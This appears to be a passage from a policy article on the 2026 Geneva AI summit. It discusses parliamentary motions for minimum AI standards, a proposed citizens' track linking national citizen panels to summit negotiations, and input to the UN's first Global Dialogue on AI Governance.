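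This is the clearest sign so far that people outside the cabinet might change the Geneva agenda. The request is specific, it differs from the priorities announced in August, and the government has answered it publicly. The cause of any change would be less clear, because several heads of large AI companies had also called for a slower pace by September, and ministers may have been changing their minds anyway. The August priorities already included "safe" use of AI and left room for new developments.

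The motions would oblige the government to seek minimum standards, but other governments could still reject them. Andrey, who supports stronger results, wrote in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo.

### A citizens' track, and the UN's first Dialogue

Some campaigners want a permanent arrangement to include the public of other countries that a summit might affect. Nobody represents these people now, since Swiss members of parliament represent only Swiss voters. On 23 March, Connected by Data and the ISWE Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, held an online workshop on the idea with the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry. More than 50 people joined, according to Connected by Data (2026).

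The proposed "citizens' track" would link international meetings on AI with citizen panels already under way in different countries. For example, panels in Chile and Switzerland might both discuss AI at work, and the track would bring their conclusions to the governments meeting in Geneva. It is modelled on a climate track that was launched at the COP30 conference in 2025 and follows the UN's yearly negotiations. The climate track's organisers measure, among other things, what institutions do in response.

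A standing track would partly make up for the summits' lack of a permanent secretariat. It could prepare panels before each host chooses its themes and record what governments do with the results.

Some people at the workshop disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees. Others warned that a badly designed track would reach only those with the interest, time and money to take part. They also thought that "multistakeholder" processes often give power to organisations with money and specialised knowledge while leaving out the wider public. Rösti has used the word "multistakeholder" to describe the kind of AI governance he wants.

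The campaigners planned to prepare a position paper, a collection of examples and a public display for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. The UN had asked for written input in the spring, and Connected by Data wanted to send an early contribution by the end of April. Chinasa Okolo, who co-wrote a critical account of the New Delhi summit, told the workshop that the Dialogue would emphasise international cooperation and an inclusive process.

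A written call lets people contribute without travelling to Geneva, but organisations with staff in the city had an advantage. IPU's *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), a briefing from the world organisation of parliaments, shows that the Dialogue shared a week and a venue with two other large UN events, the WSIS Forum and AI for Good. The IPU sent people to all three to present the parliaments' view (IPU, 2026). A small group from a poorer country could hardly have done the same. Some people at the March workshop distrusted the UN, citing reports that organisers had censored critical keynote speeches at past AI for Good events.

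As with the three deliberative panels, no government has yet promised to respond to the citizens' track. The Swiss foreign ministry is well placed to do so, because it is helping to organise the summit and its democracy section helped to launch the track. It could ask one panel a question that ministers have not yet settled, such as which extreme risks the minimum standards should cover first, and commit to replying in writing before the declaration is final.
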